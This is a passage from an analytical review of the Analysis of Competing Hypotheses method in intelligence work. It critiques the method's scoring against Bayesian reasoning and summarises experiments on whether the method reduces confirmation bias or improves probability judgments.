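One cause is that the software's scale is too narrow. Its strongest mark is worth 4 points, eight times its weakest mark above zero, which is worth 0.5. But the A1 informant is worth 4.25 bits, about 25 times the 0.17 bits of an F3 informant at 53%. The scale is still too narrow even though the analyst marks down the F3 informant three times for the same weakness, in the credibility grade, in the relevance grade and by choosing I instead of II. If the weakest mark were worth less than 0.4 points, street artist would win. The analyst could enter "neutral" for each informant instead, but then even fifty of them would count for nothing.

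The software also drops supporting evidence. As with Saddam's promise of restraint, an item can be consistent with both hypotheses and still favour one of them. If 80% of gang members and 40% of street artists paint at night, the habit adds no points to either column, but it doubles the odds that the painter is a gang member. Five independent habits of this kind would make the odds 32 to 1, or 97%, while both inconsistency scores stayed at zero. With two hypotheses, an analyst can avoid this by marking each item inconsistent with the hypothesis that makes it less likely, but that label is misleading for a habit that 40% of street artists have.

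Priors are another cause. In the graffiti cases, the background check serves as the prior, so the prior appears as a row in the matrix and does little harm to the comparison. Suppose there is no background check, only 2% of the town's graffiti suspects belong to gangs, and an A1 informant accuses one of the suspects. The inconsistency scores are 4 for street artist and 0 for gang member, which looks conclusive. But of every 1,000 suspects, 20 are gang members, and such an informant would correctly accuse 19 of them and wrongly accuse 49 of the 980 street artists. Only 19 of the 68 accused suspects, or 28%, are gang members. The analyst could add a row recording that gang members are rare, but the odds of 49 to 1 are worth 5.6 bits and no mark is worth more than 4 points, so the best result is a tie.

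The same example shows why it matters that ACH's instructions don't define "consistent". The probability of the accusation if the suspect is a gang member is 95%, but the probability that the suspect is a gang member given the accusation is 28%. An analyst who takes consistency to mean the first probability (the likelihood) would enter CC under gang member, and one who takes it to mean the second (the posterior) might enter I. Karvetski and Mandel suggest that other analysts may just judge how well the evidence and the hypothesis seem to match. Pope and Jøsang also found that Heuer's general description of the method fits either probability.

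The list of hypotheses can distort the comparison too. The National Research Council warned that including many unlikely hypotheses may give a favoured one a misleading tally. An analyst who adds three far-fetched hypotheses will probably mark most of the evidence as inconsistent with them. The favoured hypothesis then looks strong compared with the others, although its lead over its one serious rival has not changed.

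### Rows that repeat one another

Adding points and multiplying likelihood ratios both go wrong when rows are not independent. The exact rule for two items is

P(E1 and E2|H) = P(E1|H) × P(E2|E1 and H)

The second factor is the probability of the second item when the first is already known. Suppose the five informants all heard the same rumour from one person and pass it on faithfully. Once the analyst knows what the first informant said, the other four were certain to say the same, whichever hypothesis is true. Their reports each have a likelihood ratio of 1/1, so only the first informant's report changes the odds. The odds on street artist are then 3 × 0.47/0.53, or 2.7 to 1, a probability of 73%. The inconsistency score still puts 2.5 points against street artist and ranks gang member first. Multiplying all five ratios would also give the wrong answer, 62%.

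Dependence is usually partial. Suppose two informants are each right 80% of the time, but half the time the second repeats the first. The first says the suspect is a gang member, which has a likelihood ratio of 80/20, or 4. If the suspect is a gang member, the second informant will say so too with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 90%. If the suspect is a street artist, the probability is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 60%. The second report therefore has a ratio of 1.5, not 4. Starting from even odds, the two reports make it 86% probable that the suspect is a gang member, whereas treating them as independent gives 94%.

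Heuer and colleagues warned that both of their algorithms assume independent evidence and could give misleading results when items are dependent. But ACH has no rule for dividing evidence into rows or for handling rows that overlap. An analyst might enter one intelligence report as a single row or as four, and the four rows could count four times as much. The matrix format may encourage this double counting. Karvetski and Mandel describe an earlier experiment with Daniel Irwin in which ACH users tended to rate two perfectly correlated clues as if they were separate sources. The tendency became stronger when the experimenters made the overlap more obvious.

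### The dispute over falsification

The rule that only inconsistent evidence counts resembles the philosopher Karl Popper's account of science. Popper held that a single observation can refute a general law, such as "all swans are white", but no number of observations can prove one. Randolph Pherson, who wrote a handbook of analytic techniques with Heuer, has described ACH as Popper's philosophy applied to intelligence analysis.

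Mandel and other critics think this misapplies Popper's rule, which concerns universal laws. Analysts usually ask about a particular case, such as whether a suspect belongs to a gang, and very little evidence contradicts such a hypothesis outright. A reliable informant is unlikely to say that a gang member is a street artist, but it is possible, and the analyst needs to know how unlikely it is. A statement about one case can also be confirmed in a way that a universal law cannot, for instance if the suspect confesses and the gang's records include the suspect's name.

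Niemoczynski (2025) raises a different objection in *Applying Epistemology to Analysis*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. For Popper, a theory that survives a test has only avoided refutation, and surviving does not make it likely to be true. An analyst who ranks the least refuted hypothesis as the most likely therefore draws a conclusion that Popper rejected. This seems right about Popper, but it does not show that the ranking is unreasonable. If the hypotheses are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, their probabilities add up to 1, so evidence that lowers the probability of one must raise the combined probability of the others. Bayes' theorem justifies this step, which does not depend on Popper's view of testing.

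Niemoczynski also argues that ACH can lead an analyst to dismiss the possibility of a secret Indian nuclear test because nobody has detected signs of it. This is a fair warning to careless users, but Heuer used his own Indian example to warn against the same inference.

Niemoczynski would replace ACH with a matrix in which the analyst rates from 1 to 5 how well each hypothesis explains each item of evidence, then chooses the hypothesis with the highest total. His invented example has six items, including ambiguous seismic signals, new construction at India's nuclear test sites and an absence of radioactive isotopes. Concealed testing scores 20, natural seismic activity 15 and no testing 11. By his count, an analyst using ACH would instead choose natural seismic activity, because only two items count against it, compared with three for each of the others.

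The example does not show that rating fit is better, since nobody knows the right answer to an invented case. The hypotheses also overlap, because if the tremors are natural then India may well not be testing. Niemoczynski also rates the seismic signals as a better fit with testing partly because of the construction, which already has its own row, so the construction counts twice. An analyst using Bayes' theorem would raise the odds on testing once for the construction, then ask only how probable such signals are with a test and without one.

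Pope, Jøsang and McAnally (2006), in *Formal Methods of Countering Deception and Misperception in Intelligence Analysis*, also object to disconfirmation, because foreign governments, unlike physical processes, try to mislead the people who study them, and their behaviour is less regular. The most likely hypothesis may therefore have the most evidence against it. This can happen even without deception. In the case of the five weak informants, five items count against street artist and only one against gang member, yet street artist is more probable.

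Heuer's position was more moderate than Pherson's description. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* he wrote that the scientific method cannot fully apply to intuitive judgment, and that an analyst should look for evidence that rules a hypothesis out "or at least" makes it unlikely. He also treated the count of minuses as only a rough ranking. The software applies the rule more rigidly than he did because it gives supporting evidence no points.

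Looking for evidence against hypotheses also makes sense when the list is long. Suppose there are seven equally probable hypotheses, each at 14%. An item of evidence with a 1% likelihood under one of them and 50% under the other six lowers the first to 0.3% but raises each of the others only to 17%. To make a single hypothesis 89% probable, the analyst would need an item with a 50% likelihood under that hypothesis and 1% under all six rivals, and such items are probably much rarer. With only two hypotheses this difference disappears, because evidence against one is equally strong evidence for the other. Heuer's advice is therefore reasonable for deciding what to search for, but it is a poor reason to give supporting evidence a score of zero.

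### Repairs that keep the matrix

Heuer and colleagues defended simple scoring because a full probabilistic model needs many conditional probabilities, which analysts seldom have. They also thought a plain count was less misleading than a percentage, because it does not look like a probability. That is an advantage, but the software's weights are also estimates of how strong the evidence is, and they are the same for every problem and the analyst does not have to defend them. The National Research Council thought that analysts could learn to use probabilities, and mentioned that some had already applied Bayes' rule to the Cuban missile crisis and to the risk of war in the Middle East.

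The simplest repair, which Heuer suggested, is to enter a likelihood in each cell. The analyst multiplies each hypothesis's prior by all the likelihoods in its column, then divides each result by the sum of the results. The earlier guesses for the likelihood of the Iraqi radio broadcasts were 20% under no retaliation, 60% under minor actions and 70% under a major attack. With equal priors, the posteriors from this one item are 13%, 40% and 47%. Consistency marks would lose the small difference between minor actions and a major attack.

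Weakly diagnostic items matter when there are many of them. In Heuer's fourth step, analysts delete items with no diagnosticity, and a rough scale of marks makes it easy to delete weakly diagnostic ones as well. Pope and colleagues give an abstract example in which two strong items clearly favour one hypothesis, but its lead shrinks when the analyst restores four weak ones. They think weak items are especially worth keeping when the other side may be trying to deceive, because it might fake the strong signs and overlook the minor ones.

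A Bayesian network can solve the problem of dependent rows because it includes links between items of evidence, which likelihoods in cells do not. Valtorta and colleagues showed that an ordinary matrix is equivalent to a simple network in which every arrow runs from a hypothesis to an item of evidence, so it cannot represent two reports that share a source. They thought this limitation was especially serious for rumours and deception. In their larger network for the Abadan oil facilities, they added intermediate variables, such as the level of threat, that connect several items. For the five informants, an analyst could add a variable for the content of the original rumour and make all five reports depend on it.

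The drawback is that somebody has to supply all the probabilities, because they cannot be derived automatically from the marks. Valtorta and colleagues proposed starting values for converting a matrix, which they stressed the analyst should refine. An item gets a likelihood of one divided by the number of items if the hypothesis is true, and 10% if it is false. With their seven items, this is 14% compared with 10%, which slightly favours the hypothesis. But they gave the same values to a plus and a minus, so until the analyst changed them, an item marked as evidence against a hypothesis would support it. *BARD* (2020) describes a way for groups to build such networks together using a Delphi process, in which people make their judgments separately and revise them after seeing what others thought.

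Pope and Jøsang's version uses subjective logic, which separates disbelief from ignorance. An opinion about a statement consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1, and a separate base rate. To get a single probability, the analyst multiplies the uncertainty by the base rate and adds the belief. For example, with a belief of 0.7, a disbelief of 0.1, an uncertainty of 0.2 and a base rate of 0.5, the probability is 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 80%.

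This suits the grade F, which means that the source's reliability cannot be judged. An analyst who knows nothing about an informant has an uncertainty of 1, while one who has seen an informant be right in exactly half of many cases has a belief and a disbelief of 0.5 each. Both opinions give 50%, so neither informant's report changes the odds now. But the unknown informant is worth investigating, because they may turn out to be very good or very bad. *An evidential model for the analysis of competing hypotheses* similarly uses belief functions, a related branch of mathematics, to represent uncertainty about how much weight an item deserves.

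In Pope and Jøsang's procedure, the analyst judges how likely a sign is if the hypothesis is true and if it is false, and the software calculates the sign's diagnosticity from these two judgements. With several hypotheses, "false" covers all the rivals, so if the priors are equal, the likelihood under "false" is the average of the rivals' likelihoods. For the Iraqi broadcasts, the likelihood is 20% if Iraq was not going to retaliate and 65% if it was, the average of 60% for minor actions and 70% for a major attack. The ratio is about 3 to 1 in favour of retaliation. If the analyst later decided that a major attack was much less probable than minor actions, the 65% would move towards 60%, even though the analyst had not changed any likelihood in the table.

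## Tests of whether the method reduces confirmation bias

Bayes' theorem and inconsistency scores both start from the analyst's own ratings, so an analyst who rates evidence too generously for a favourite hypothesis will get a slanted answer from either. Heuer hoped that the matrix would make slanted ratings less common, and researchers have been testing this since 2004.

### What would count as less bias

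Confirmation bias can enter an inquiry at several points. Suppose a detective thinks a murder victim's husband is guilty. She might ask about his debts but never check his alibi. She might check it but give less weight to the neighbour who supports it than to the one who heard shouting. She might count only the evidence against him when she adds everything up. Or she might remain just as sure after learning that the shouting came from another house.

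Each experiment on ACH measured only some of the habits that make up confirmation bias. Each also needed a comparison group that showed the bias, since a method cannot reduce a bias that people do not have.

### Weighing new evidence

In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2004), Cheikes, Brown and colleagues asked 24 employees of a large research company to judge why a gun turret exploded on the battleship USS Iowa in 1989. The US Navy had considered three causes: a crewman ramming the powder bags in too hard, static electricity igniting the powder, or the gun captain hiding an incendiary device among the bags. Nobody has settled the question, so the experiment could not test whether participants were right.

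The researchers randomly assigned 12 of the 24 participants to use ACH. This group took a short tutorial, then read 60 items of evidence in four rounds of 15, rating each item against each hypothesis from −2 to +2 as they read. The other 12 read the same items and rated them all at the end. After each round, everyone divided 100 points among the three hypotheses to show how likely they thought each one was.

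The researchers then checked whether people who gave a hypothesis more points after one round also rated the next round's evidence as more favourable to it. The likelihood of a new piece of evidence should not depend on how probable the hypothesis seemed beforehand, so unbiased people with the same background knowledge should show a correlation near zero. The correlation was 0.31. Some of this may not be bias, because an engineer who knows a lot about static electricity might favour that explanation from the start and also find later evidence for it stronger.

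Participants seldom misread which way an item pointed, giving a rating opposite to the researchers' own only 14 times out of 984. But they rated evidence for a favoured hypothesis as stronger than comparable evidence for its rivals. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner, Adelman and colleagues, 2008), the journal article on the same experiment, called this a weighting bias and not an interpretation bias. If the same is true of other matrices, bias will seldom change whether a cell says "consistent" or "inconsistent". It is more likely to affect the choice between "inconsistent" and "very inconsistent", and the grades for credibility and relevance, so a reader should check those most carefully.

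ACH made little difference overall. The correlation was 0.28 with it and 0.36 without, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The researchers then separated the 12 people who had worked as intelligence analysts from the 12 who had not.

| Correlation between confidence and later ratings | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analysts | 0.30 (5 people) | 0.18 (7 people) |
| Others | 0.19 (7 people) | 0.77 (5 people) |
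| Everyone | 0.28 (12 people) | 0.36 (12 people) |

Among people without analysis experience, those who used ACH showed much less bias. Among analysts, the ACH users showed slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant. The result for people without analysis experience is the best evidence that ACH reduces confirmation bias, but it rests on a comparison of seven people with five. The researchers had not recruited people by experience, so they made the split after the fact. Their significance test also treated each person's nine observations as independent, which makes the result look stronger than it is.

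Timing is another possible explanation, because the ACH group rated evidence as it arrived and the comparison group rated it later. The researchers found no sign that the delay mattered, but they could check this only among the analysts, whose bias ACH had not reduced. Karvetski and Mandel consider the study too small to rely on for either positive or negative findings.

The experiment also tested whether people give up their first answer. The researchers arranged the evidence so that the early rounds favoured ramming or sabotage but the full set, in their judgment, best supported static electricity. After all 60 items, both groups still gave ramming the most points on average. ACH users raised static electricity from 23 points to 32, while the others lowered it from 30 to 28.5. This hints at a benefit, but individuals varied so much that the difference was not significant. For example, one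 person cut static electricity from 72 points to 30 and another raised it from 20 to 60.

ACH changed how people handled neutral items. When people without ACH wrongly rated a neutral item as evidence for or against a hypothesis after the first round, they usually treated it as support (61 of 78 times). ACH users made this mistake somewhat more often, but were about as likely to count the item against a hypothesis as for it (they counted it in favour 53 of 101 times). The tutorial's emphasis on contrary evidence may explain this. However, the change did not reduce confirmation bias, because people made these mistakes about hypotheses they did not favour as well as those they did. Karvetski and Mandel later found that ACH users in the graffiti experiment also gave uneven ratings to evidence that favoured neither hypothesis.

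In *Cognitive Bias in Intelligence Analysis*, Whitesmith (2022) tested the version of ACH that the UK government taught its intelligence analysts in 2016 and 2017. Her 46 participants were seven members of the UK intelligence community and 39 staff and students of King's College London. They judged a disguised version of the intelligence on Iraq's biological and nuclear weapons from before the 2003 invasion. ACH did not significantly reduce the share of people who showed confirmation bias, or the share who showed serial position effects, in which people give too much weight to the evidence they received first or last.

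Whitesmith attributes the slant in the Iowa experiment mostly to a primacy effect, in which people give too much weight to early evidence, rather than to confirmation bias. The two are hard to tell apart when a person's favourite hypothesis comes from the first evidence they read. Either way, ACH did not reliably remove the slant.

In her own experiment, the possibility that a source was lying most influenced how credible people found the information. The version of ACH she tested asked for credibility ratings but gave no guidance on how to make them and left them out of the score. Heuer designed ACH to analyse deception, so this was a serious gap.

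### Looking for evidence

Failing to look for evidence of innocence can send the wrong person to prison. *Tunnel Vision in Decisions on Guilt* (Maegherman, 2023) discusses the American case of Ronald Cotton, whom a rape victim mistakenly identified as her attacker. Cotton had an alibi, but the people who decided his guilt did not properly consider it.

In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues (2021) gave 191 law students a case with a main suspect and let them ask six questions from a list of 24. Half the questions would bring out incriminating information and the other half exonerating information. Some students had learned about ACH, and the others had read general information about biases.

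Both groups chose more of the exonerating questions and rated the exonerating evidence as more important. After seeing the answers, both groups thought the suspect less likely to be guilty, with no difference between them. Only about a third of the ACH group reported using the matrix, and on average they rated its helpfulness at 57 out of 100.

The experiment is a weak test of whether ACH corrects a one-sided search, because the comparison group showed no sign of looking mainly for proof of guilt. Legal training may be one reason. In her doctoral thesis, *Facilitating falsification in legal decision-making*, Maegherman concluded that law students pay more attention to alternative scenarios than research on the general public had suggested. The comparison group had also just read about biases, so the experiment compared ACH with a warning rather than with no intervention. That comparison matters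 to an agency deciding what to teach, because a short warning takes much less time than training in an eight-step procedure.

Asking mostly exonerating questions also makes the search uneven. This suits a court that presumes innocence, but an analyst who looked mainly for evidence against every hypothesis could miss the evidence that separates the two strongest hypotheses.

### Laying out the ratings

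Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, tested whether it helps to put the hypotheses in columns, as Heuer did. They gave 161 staff and students at a UK university problems with two hypotheses and 12 items of evidence, with the consistency ratings already filled in. One group saw an ACH-style matrix, another saw the same matrix with the hypotheses in rows, and the third read a paragraph about each hypothesis.

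The researchers designed the problems so that a person's choice would show which evidence they had counted. The numbers in this table are invented but work the same way.

| | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Choice if counting only support | Choice if counting only contrary evidence | Choice if counting both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 6 for, 5 against | 4 for, 1 against | A | B | B |
| Problem 2 | 3 for, 1 against | 8 for, 2 against | B | A | B |

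The students were classified by their answers to a problem of the first type. Over half (56.5%) chose A, apparently because they counted only support. Most people who had the ACH-style matrix or read text chose A, though the majority with the matrix was small enough to be due to chance. Most people with the turned matrix chose B. If layout made no difference, a gap this large between the groups would arise by chance only about once in 100 experiments.

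Dhami and colleagues also gave people two problems in which only the credibility of the evidence should have changed the answer. Layout made no difference. In each group, 75% to 78% of those who chose the expected hypothesis in the first problem switched in the second.

The researchers suggest that the turned matrix may help because people find it easier to compare marks along a line than down a column. They also suggest that it lets people consider one hypothesis at a time, which puts less strain on memory. The second explanation fits the results less well, because the paragraphs of text also dealt with one hypothesis at a time and did not help. The finding comes from one problem and needs to be replicated.

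The ratings were already in the table, so the experiment is evidence about Heuer's fifth step, ranking the hypotheses, but not his third, rating the evidence across the rows. An analyst could fill in the table as Heuer recommends and then swap its rows and columns before ranking the hypotheses. Nobody seems to have tested this combination, though it would take almost no effort.

### Whether analysts have the bias

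Belton and Dhami, in *Cognitive biases and debiasing in intelligence analysis*, note that people often portray analysts as uncritical and biased. Experiments on analysts have given mixed results. In 1989 Martin Tolcott and two colleagues had US Army intelligence analysts work in pairs to predict which of three routes an enemy would attack along. The pairs then received 45 reports, most of them neutral, which supported the two most likely routes equally. Cheikes and colleagues report that the pairs generally became more confident in their first choice, whichever it was. They usually recognised contrary reports but gave them less weight, and sometimes dismissed them as enemy deception.

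In the Iowa experiment, the analysts also rated evidence in line with their existing views, but less than the others did (a correlation of 0.23, compared with 0.47).

Dhami and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in a second study, with 62 Dutch military intelligence analysts and officer cadets. Each participant saw ACH-style matrices with the ratings filled in and solved both types of problem in the table above. About 66% took both supporting and contrary evidence into account, 19% counted only supporting evidence, and 15% counted only contrary evidence. When the credibility of the evidence changed, 83% correctly changed their answer. The share was 98% among those who counted both kinds of evidence, 73% among those who counted only supporting evidence, and 33% among those who counted only contrary evidence.

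ACH's scoring rule counts only contrary evidence, and the people whose choices matched this rule responded least to the credibility of the evidence. There were only nine of them, and nobody had told them to use the rule or given them the software's credibility weights. Most analysts in the study already did better than the rule requires by using both supporting and contrary evidence. In the 2019 trial with 50 analysts, Dhami et al. likewise found that most people in both groups used both kinds. In a survey, 113 UK analysts reported using careful strategies at least as often as quick, intuitive ones at every stage of their work, although people may describe their own habits too favorably.

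These studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things. The Dutch analysts had no favourite hypothesis, and the researchers had already decided how each item of evidence bore on each hypothesis. The analysts could show that they did not simply count the items supporting each hypothesis, but they could not overrate evidence for a view they held. The Army analysts and the participants in the Iowa experiment could, and many did. Dhami and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether analysts interpret new evidence to suit an existing hypothesis. Analysts probably seldom ignore contrary evidence, but they may often underrate it, and refusing to count supporting evidence does not correct that.

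A reader on the annotation site Hypothesis (2024) suggests a different explanation, that analysts might show little bias because Heuer's ideas have already spread through the profession. This is possible, and it would mean that an experiment comparing trained and untrained analysts understates what he achieved. The Dutch analysts took part on the first day of a course, so that course cannot explain their results, though earlier training might. But the law students also looked for contrary evidence, and they had probably never heard of Heuer. The explanation would be hard to test now without analysts from before his time.

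*Predicting Serial Position Effects*, a chapter of Whitesmith's book, pools earlier studies and finds no compelling evidence that either bias affects intelligence work differently from other work. It suggests that order effects probably depend on conditions such as the amount of information, how much people must remember and whether they have to answer for their judgments. Whitesmith would rather improve these conditions than rely on ACH. A written matrix ought to help with memory, but it had no measurable benefit in her experiment.

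### What the experiments could have missed

Some assessments of ACH have been favourable. In 2006 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, described a comparison by Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, as showing that ACH had significant advantages over less formal approaches. But Folker measured correct answers, not bias, and Cheikes and colleagues call his results mixed because ACH helped analysts find the correct answer to only one of his two problems. In *An Evidence-Based Evaluation of 12 Core Structured Analytic Techniques* (2017), Stephen Coulthart judged the evidence for ACH credible. He was writing before the experiments with the UK participants, the law students and the Dutch analysts, when the main direct tests were Folker's and the one on the Iowa explosion.

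A better defence is that most of the experiments were too small to detect a modest benefit. Whitesmith calculated that her experiment had a 78% chance of detecting a large effect (a difference of 0.8 standard deviations between the groups' averages), a 45% chance of detecting a medium effect (0.5) and a 23% chance of detecting a small one (0.3). The experiment with 191 law students was large enough to detect a medium effect more than 90% of the time, assuming equal groups, but the students showed no confirmation bias for ACH to reduce.

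The experiments make it unlikely that ACH reliably and greatly reduces confirmation bias, though they do not show that it has no effect. Agencies assumed roughly that large a benefit when they made it a standard technique. Small samples also weaken the evidence in its favour, since the one clear benefit came from 12 people. The 2024 paper by Dhami and colleagues appears to be the latest experiment on the question, and Dhami's publications from 2025 and 2026 include no new test of ACH.

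Defenders might also say that participants did not use the method properly. Most of the law students never used the matrix, and many of the 50 analysts departed from the instructions, so the results don't settle how well the method works when people carefully follow all eight steps. But agencies need to know what happens when they train ordinary analysts, many of whom also use only parts of the method. Someone who follows every step may do better than the averages suggest, though no experiment has shown this.

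A more important limitation is that in the studies of the Iowa explosion, the Iraqi weapons and the Dutch analysts, the researchers supplied the hypotheses and the evidence, which are most of what Heuer wanted analysts to work out for themselves. Participants did not have to think of an explanation that nobody had mentioned, or discuss the list with colleagues who saw the problem differently. None of the three experiments measured whether ACH makes people more likely to think of a missing hypothesis, such as concealment in Heuer's Indian example.

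## Tests of whether it makes probability judgments more accurate

Agencies want less biased analysts because they expect them to be right more often. Researchers can test accuracy directly only on problems with known answers, and the Iowa explosion is not one of them. Some have therefore invented problems whose answers can be calculated with probability theory.

### The trial with 50 analysts

*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) describes an experiment in which 50 UK intelligence analysts worked on one such problem. The researchers reported the accuracy of the analysts' probabilities separately, but from the same experiment. The analysts averaged 14 months' experience. Half of them, chosen at random, received half a day of ACH training from their organisation's own trainers and were told to use all eight steps. The others could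 use any approach and received the training afterwards.

Analysts had to judge how likely it was that a man picked at random from Zuma, an invented region, belonged to each of its four tribes. They knew each tribe's share of the population and the percentage of its members who had each of 12 attributes. For example, 10% of the Acanda tribe are under 40, 75% use social media and 90% practise a religion. The man was under 40, used social media and did not practise a religion. He had taken a truth serum, so analysts could rely on his answers.

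Bayes' theorem gives the right answers. For the Acanda, the prior is the tribe's 5% share of the population, and the 12 likelihoods include 0.10 for the man's age, 0.75 for social media and 0.10 for not practising a religion.

| | Acanda | Bango | Conda | Dengo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 5% | 20% | 30% | 45% |
| Probability from the 12 attributes alone | about 35% | about 16% | about 34% | about 15% |
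| Probability from both | 8% | 15% | 46% | 31% |

The middle row shows the answer if all the tribes were the same size. The attributes favour Acanda and Conda about equally, and Conda is far more probable only because it has six times as many members. An analyst who ignored the population shares could use all 12 attributes correctly and still be unable to choose between the two.

The calculation assumes that the attributes are independent within each tribe. The problem did not include this assumption, and in a real population religion and traditional clothing would probably be correlated. The researchers found no sign in the analysts' notes that anyone had considered such correlations.

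| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Average error per tribe, in percentage points | 26 | 21 |
| Sum of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
| Chose the most probable tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of the attributes | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Used the population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |

ACH users were slightly less accurate. If ACH made no difference, a gap this large would appear about one time in seven. The 95% confidence interval runs from ACH reducing the error by 2 points to increasing it by 11. These figures are too weak to support the researchers' conclusion that ACH can make analysis worse, but they suggest that any benefit on this problem is small.

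Both groups did badly. The analysts did better than random numbers between 0% and 100%, which would have had an average error of 33 points. But someone who read none of the evidence and gave every tribe 25% would have had an error of 13.5 points, and someone who gave each tribe its share of the population would have had one of 9.5 points.

### Why better ratings did not lead to better answers

The man belongs to exactly one tribe, so the four probabilities should add up to 100%. When most people judge several exclusive possibilities one at a time, their probabilities add up to more than 100%, because each possibility seems to have something in its favour. Psychologists call this the unpacking effect. It did not appear when the analysts judged only whether the man came from a tribe hostile to their government (Acanda or Conda) or a friendly one (the other two). Those two probabilities added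 up to 95% with ACH and 98% without.

The excess was larger among ACH users, though again the difference could be due to chance. The procedure has no step that would have corrected the excess, because the matrix only ranks the hypotheses.

ACH did help analysts judge which attributes were useful. The researchers measured how much each attribute improves the chance of picking the right tribe, and ACH users' ratings followed this measure much more closely than other analysts' ratings did. One would hope for this result, since ACH users compare each piece of evidence with each hypothesis. It was the trial's clearest difference between the groups in quality of judgment. But ACH users who rated the attributes well were hardly more accurate than those who rated them badly, while among the other analysts, good ratings went with smaller errors.

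The researchers suggested that ACH directs analysts' attention to the evidence but gives them a poor rule for combining it. This is a guess, but other results from the trial fit it. Few ACH users took the population shares into account, since the method has no step for priors. Twenty of the 25 ACH users ranked at least two tribes as equal, compared with three of the 16 other participants whose full rankings the researchers could check. Ties are likely when an analyst converts percentages into five kinds of mark. Nine of the 25 ACH users reached a conclusion that did not match their final matrix.

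Coarse marks can also make analysts who agree about the evidence disagree about the answer. Suppose five items count mildly against hypothesis A and three count more strongly against hypothesis B. Everyone enters five single minuses for A, for a total of 5. Someone quick to use the double minus gives B three of them, for a total of 6, and prefers A. Someone reluctant to use it gives B three single minuses, for a total of 3, and prefers B. They differ only in where they draw the line between "inconsistent" and "very inconsistent", which the instructions do not define.

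However, most analysts did not apply the method as taught. Only five of the 25 ACH users ranked the tribes by inconsistent evidence alone, while 19 also counted supporting evidence. The trial is therefore better evidence about what happens when an agency trains people in ACH than about the scoring rule itself.

The comparison group had no training, but 16 of its 25 members drew a matrix, 14 of them with the hypotheses across the top. Dhami and colleagues later wrote that 80% of this group had made an ACH-style matrix, but that figure includes four analysts who made a list and two who put the hypotheses in the rows. Since most of the group made a table without being told to, the trial mainly compared ACH with tables the analysts devised themselves. Many of those tables kept more of the information. For example, eight analysts added up the percentages for each tribe. They should have multiplied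 them, but adding preserves differences that ACH's marks would lose.

ACH users were more thorough. All but two listed all 12 attributes, compared with 17 of the 25 others, and 15 checked how their conclusion would change if an assumption were wrong, compared with one of the others. These habits did not make the answers more accurate in this trial, but an agency might value them because they make an analyst's work easier to review.

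### Uncertain sources and repeated evidence

Analysts seldom have exact percentages, so Karvetski and Mandel used the graffiti cases, in which the evidence comes as words such as "likely" and as grades for informants. Their 227 participants were Canadian graduates recruited online. Before seeing any case, each person stated the probability they attached to each word and grade. The researchers could then use Bayes' theorem to calculate the answer implied by that person's own numbers.

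This test measures coherence, which is whether a person's probabilities agree with one another. The cases were invented, so there was no true answer to whether a suspect belonged to a gang. Coherence is worth measuring because people with more coherent probabilities also tend to make more accurate forecasts.

When a completely reliable informant accused the suspect but the other two items of evidence pointed the other way, participants' own numbers implied a 71% probability that the suspect was a gang member. On average, participants gave 67% for gang member and 51% for street artist, a total of 118%. When the researchers rescaled each person's two answers to add up to 100%, the average for gang member fell to 58%.

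ACH did not measurably change how far people's answers were from the ones their own numbers implied. The experiment also included pairs of cases that were identical except that the two hypotheses were swapped. Someone who reasoned the same way both times would have given the same answers with the labels swapped. After allowing for the swap, ACH users' answers to the two cases differed by 22 points on average, and other participants' by 18. The gap is small and on the edge of statistical significance, but one would expect a structured method to make answers more consistent.

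ACH users also gave weight to worthless evidence. Karvetski and Mandel estimated that an informant whom participants considered no better than a coin toss still had about a third as much effect on the matrix as one they considered certain to be right. Participants seem inclined to mark a claim "consistent" whoever makes it.

An online form led the ACH users through the grades, marks and totals, and the totals counted only inconsistent evidence. Most ACH users in the 50-analyst trial had not followed that rule, so this experiment weakens the defence that ACH works when people follow it. The defence remains somewhat plausible, because the form left out the steps of thinking of hypotheses and searching for evidence.

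In Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, people acting as analysts judged three mutually exclusive hypotheses before and after using ACH. Their probabilities were less coherent afterwards, and no more accurate than those of a comparison group. Averages of several people's answers were more accurate before ACH than after it, and the gap grew with the size of the group. Averaging should have removed any random noise that ACH added to individual answers, so the method probably pushed many people in the same wrong direction.

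In this experiment, ACH users tended to count two perfectly correlated clues as separate evidence. This is probably because the second clue fits each hypothesis exactly as well as the first, so an analyst who considers one row at a time will give both rows the same marks. Each mark is reasonable, and the analyst makes the mistake only when adding the rows together.

Karvetski and colleagues also tested a method that breaks Bayes' theorem into parts. It did not improve accuracy either, or help people deal with the overlapping clues. Heuer's suggested fix, entering likelihoods instead of marks, is therefore unlikely to be enough by itself, because someone still has to notice when two rows contain the same information and merge them.

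### What did reduce the errors

The researchers in the 50-analyst trial got much larger gains in accuracy by correcting the analysts' probabilities afterwards. They replaced each person's four numbers with the closest set that added up to 100%, which usually means subtracting the same amount from each. If an analyst gives the four tribes 40%, 40%, 50% and 50%, the total is 180%, so each number drops by 20 points, to 20%, 20%, 30% and 30%. The average error falls from 20 points to 8.5.

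Across all 50 analysts, this correction cut the average error by 35%, from 23 points to 15. Dividing each number by the total would have reduced it slightly further, to 13. The ACH users' disadvantage came almost entirely from their higher totals, so they gained more from the correction, and afterward the two groups differed by only about one point.

The correction mostly moves inflated numbers towards 25% each, and adds no knowledge about the man's tribe. Giving every tribe 25% would have produced an error of 13.5 points. To test whether the analysts' numbers contained any information, the researchers compared them with the same numbers assigned to the tribes at random. The error was 13 points for the real answers and 16 for the shuffled ones, so the analysts had only a slight idea of which tribes were more likely.

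This kind of correction also requires a complete list of hypotheses. If the true explanation is missing from the matrix, rescaling divides its probability among the wrong hypotheses.

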